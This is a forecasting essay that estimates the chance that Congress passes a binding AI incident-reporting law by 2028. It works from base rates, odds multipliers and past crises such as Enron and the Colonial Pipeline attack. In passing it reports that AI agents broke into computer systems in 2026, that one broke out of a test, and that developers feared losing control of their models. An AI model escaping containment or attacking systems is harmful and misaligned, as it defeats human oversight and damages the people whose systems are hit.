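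Narrower duties have done better. Congress passed the first children's online privacy law inside a spending bill in 1998 and the cyber reporting law inside another in 2022. An AI incident-reporting duty is closer to these in scope. However, the FRONTIER Act would combine it with limits on state law, and a dispute over such limits stopped the broad privacy bill. The reporting duty's chances probably depend more on whether sponsors separate it from those limits than on the details of the reporting rule.

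Most of these rates also describe a single bill, while the question asks whether any suitable provision will pass. Counting by Congress fits better, since the deadline covers almost exactly one new Congress. No successes in five would give a rate of zero, so Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

*(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14 percent*

A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5/6, or about 8 percent. Serious proposals to regulate frontier developers have existed only since 2023, so someone could argue for counting just two Congresses. The first rule would then give 25 percent and the alternative 17 percent.

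### Why more bills do not mean much better odds

A tempting shortcut is to count the bills and treat each as another chance. If *n* bills each have a chance *p* of passing, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

AI bills' chances of passing are not independent, because one filibuster, committee chair or veto threat can stop all of them at once. If they were independent, ten bills with a 3 percent chance each would give a 26 percent chance that at least one passes, and fifty would give a 78 percent chance.

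Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that party leaders agree to pass some AI safety law. If they agree, each bill has a 30 percent chance, and if they don't, every bill fails. Each bill still has a 3 percent chance overall, because 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The chance that at least one passes is now:

*0.10 × [1 − (1 − 0.30)ⁿ]*

| Number of bills | If outcomes were independent | If all depend on an agreement |
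|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 10.0% |

In the second column of results, the chance of an agreement limits the total to 10 percent, however many bills there are. Extra bills help only by giving leaders more texts to choose from. In the Senate in September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

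### Adding the two routes

A federal AI safety law could pass on its own or as part of a larger bill. Adding the two probabilities would double-count cases where both routes would have worked. A forecaster can avoid this by applying the larger-bill probability only to cases where the stand-alone bill fails.

A committee approved an AI bill with reporting duties for companies in one of the last two Congresses, so the starting chance of committee approval is 50 percent. After approval, a 5 percent chance of passing alone seems reasonable. The rate for all Senate bills past committee was 21 to 29 percent, but those included post office names, and none of the ten AI bills of July 2024 passed that term. For the vehicle route, 15 percent is toward the upper end of the 7 to 18 percent range for all such bills. This allows for how often Congress has used vehicles for AI provisions. Together:

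*0.05 + (0.95 × 0.15) = 0.19*

If no committee approves a bill, negotiators could still add the duty to a large package late in the year. A 4 percent chance allows for that. The starting estimate is then:

*(0.5 × 0.19) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12, or about 12 percent*

This estimate falls between the 8 and 14 percent obtained by counting Congresses. Both methods draw on much of the same recent history, so their agreement is reassuring but not independent proof.

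### Adjusting for 2027 and 2028

The next step multiplies odds instead of probabilities, because multiplying a probability could push it above 100 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 12 percent chance is odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. The multipliers below are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Condition | Central multiplier | Plausible range |
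|---|---|---|
| Democratic majorities in both chambers | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Opposition from the president | 0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Public opinion | 1.2 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Incidents of 2026 and the response to them | 2.0 | 1.3–3.0 |

New majorities will bring in committee chairs who are friendlier to binding rules from January 2027, and Smith and two coauthors think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. This raises the chance of a law only modestly, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and many Republicans will want to override state laws in return for their votes.

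Trump could veto an AI safety law, since he opposes "robust regulation" and will be president throughout the forecast period. But a reporting rule is among the mildest duties Congress could impose, and if it were part of a defense or spending bill, he would have to veto the whole bill to block it. He has also said that he doesn't mind guardrails.

Polls generally find that most people favor regulating AI. But Smith and coauthors note that AI was rarely a major issue in the 2026 campaign, so few members of Congress are likely to lose their seats over it.

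The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 gave members of Congress a concrete example of what companies would have to report. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals from both parties amid worries that developers are losing control of their models. Large developers also have less reason to resist a reporting duty that some states already impose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state rules reflecting industry practice had become law, while the strictest proposals had failed.

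Congress's response in September is a reason not to choose a larger multiplier. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found growing pressure to act but little agreement on what to do. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the midterms was nearly gone.

The central multipliers have a product of 2.16, which raises the odds from 0.136 to 0.295, a probability of about 23 percent. Using the lowest value in every row gives 7 percent, and using the highest gives 51 percent. The estimate assumes no AI accident or attack much worse than those of 2026.

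A committee vote would change the forecast more than almost any speech or new bill. With the same multipliers, committee approval would raise the estimate from 23 percent to about 34 percent. If no committee had approved a bill by mid-2028, the estimate would fall to about 8 percent, or lower if the remaining bills that could carry the law had no room for it.

### The case for trusting low base rates

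Congress has never passed a binding rule for frontier developers, so a forecast of "no" would have been right each time it considered one. News coverage encourages forecasters to overestimate a bill's chances, because reporters cover hearings, drafts and negotiations but not a committee chair's decision to leave a bill unscheduled. The Senate talks of September 2026, for example, stalled soon after Gold reported that a bill was imminent.

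Experts who expected Congress to pass little have also done well. While Republicans were trying to override state AI laws in late 2025, the Institute for Law & AI thought the most likely result was no legislation and doubted that the defense bill would include a moratorium. Both predictions held through November 2026. The Kids Online Safety Act is a particularly strong warning against expecting a bill to pass, since it died even though 91 senators voted for it.

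The record of crowd forecasts is limited evidence of their accuracy. The RAND question's final forecast of 1 percent came just before the deadline, when almost anyone could see that no law was coming. Polymarket's 2025 version of the AI safety bill question also ended in "no", according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, but a few questions with the same outcome can't show whether a probability of 10 or 30 percent was right.

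The more serious problem is that the sample is tiny. After five Congresses without a law, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 45 percent on the chance of passage per Congress, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. The base rate is therefore strong evidence against near-certainty that a law will pass, but it can't rule out odds close to even. It also comes mostly from years before AI agents had broken into computer systems.

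### Shocks that produced laws and shocks that did not

The opposing view is that Congress does little for years and then acts quickly after a crisis. *Will there be major AI legislation before 2025*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that Congress "can turn on a dime" if its leaders want it to. In 2020, for example, COVID-19 displaced much of the planned agenda, and members used that year's NDAA for pandemic supply chain policies. The essay adds that expectations can matter too, because people put less work into a bill they expect to fail.

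The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is one of the best examples. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved a stronger one on June 18. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 in July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's admission. The law created a regulator for auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts.

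The table below compares that case with eight others.

| Shock | Response from Congress | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Alone |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Alone |
| Enron's collapse, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months | Alone |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Stricter aircraft certification | 21 months | Spending law |
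| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, May 2021 | Cyber incident reporting | 10 months | Spending law |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Wider background checks failed in the Senate, 54–46 | – | – |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | No general data security law by January 2025 | – | – |
| Cambridge Analytica scandal, March 2018 | No general privacy law by January 2025 | – | – |
| East Palestine train derailment, February 2023 | No rail safety law by January 2025 | – | – |

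Five of the nine shocks produced a major law, but the true share is probably lower, because famous laws are easier to remember than crises that led to no law.

The Colonial Pipeline case is the closest parallel to AI incident reporting. The company shut down a pipeline that carries much of the East Coast's fuel after criminals locked some of its computers and demanded a ransom. Negotiators left an incident-reporting requirement out of the defense bill that December, but Congress passed it in a spending law three months later. A forecaster who had treated the omission as final would have been wrong.

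Having a nearly finished bill helped both there and in 2002. Frontier AI now has such a bill in the FRONTIER Act, which already contains a 72-hour reporting rule. But a crisis does not remove an organized opponent or settle a dispute between parties. The background-check proposal won a Senate majority but not the 60 votes it needed. Privacy scandals did not end the dispute over state laws, which AI legislation also faces.

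The 2026 break-ins had not led to a law after five months, but it is too soon to count them as shocks that failed to produce one. Sarbanes-Oxley became law eight months after Enron's collapse, and the cyber reporting law ten months after the pipeline attack. The break-ins also did little visible harm to the public compared with most of the shocks that led to laws.

One way to combine the two views is to forecast each situation separately. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a much more damaging AI incident early enough for Congress to respond by the end of 2028. If it happens, give the reporting law a 50 percent chance, a little below the five in nine from the table. If not, keep the earlier 23 percent:

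*(0.30 × 0.50) + (0.70 × 0.23) = 0.31*

Rounding the estimate to 30 percent avoids false precision and allows for some double counting, because past rates already include years with crises. The estimate would be about 26 percent if the chance of a major incident were 10 percent, and about 39 percent if that chance were 60 percent. The wider range of 15 to 50 percent also reflects doubts about the multipliers.

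### An agency instruction or an executive order

An instruction to an agency is much easier to pass than a binding duty. There seems to be about an 80 percent chance, with a range of 65 to 90, that by the same deadline Congress will direct an agency to study, plan or test a system for reporting AI incidents. Most enacted AI provisions are instructions of this kind, the fiscal 2026 NDAA alone had 37 AI sections, and Congress will probably pass at least two more defense acts before 2029. The main risk is that a dispute over a larger AI package blocks a harmless provision. Passage would not be evidence that a binding duty is close, since Congress often orders a study when members can't agree on a rule.

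The president can issue an executive order without committee approval or the votes of 60 senators. As long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, Trump could use it to require incident reports, as Biden did to require reports on large training runs. But Trump has so far preferred voluntary reviews. The chance of an order with compulsory requirements by the end of 2028 is about 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 35. Most of that chance depends on a serious accident, after which the White House could act within days.

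A 30 percent chance of a law and a 20 percent chance of an order give an estimated 40 percent chance of at least one. The figure would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent, if the two were independent, but it is lower because the same accident could prompt both. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a slightly lower chance, 35 percent, to a law, regulation or order mandating safety checks. Their question covered more kinds of government action but involved a heavier duty than reporting, and they answered it before AI agents had broken out of a test.
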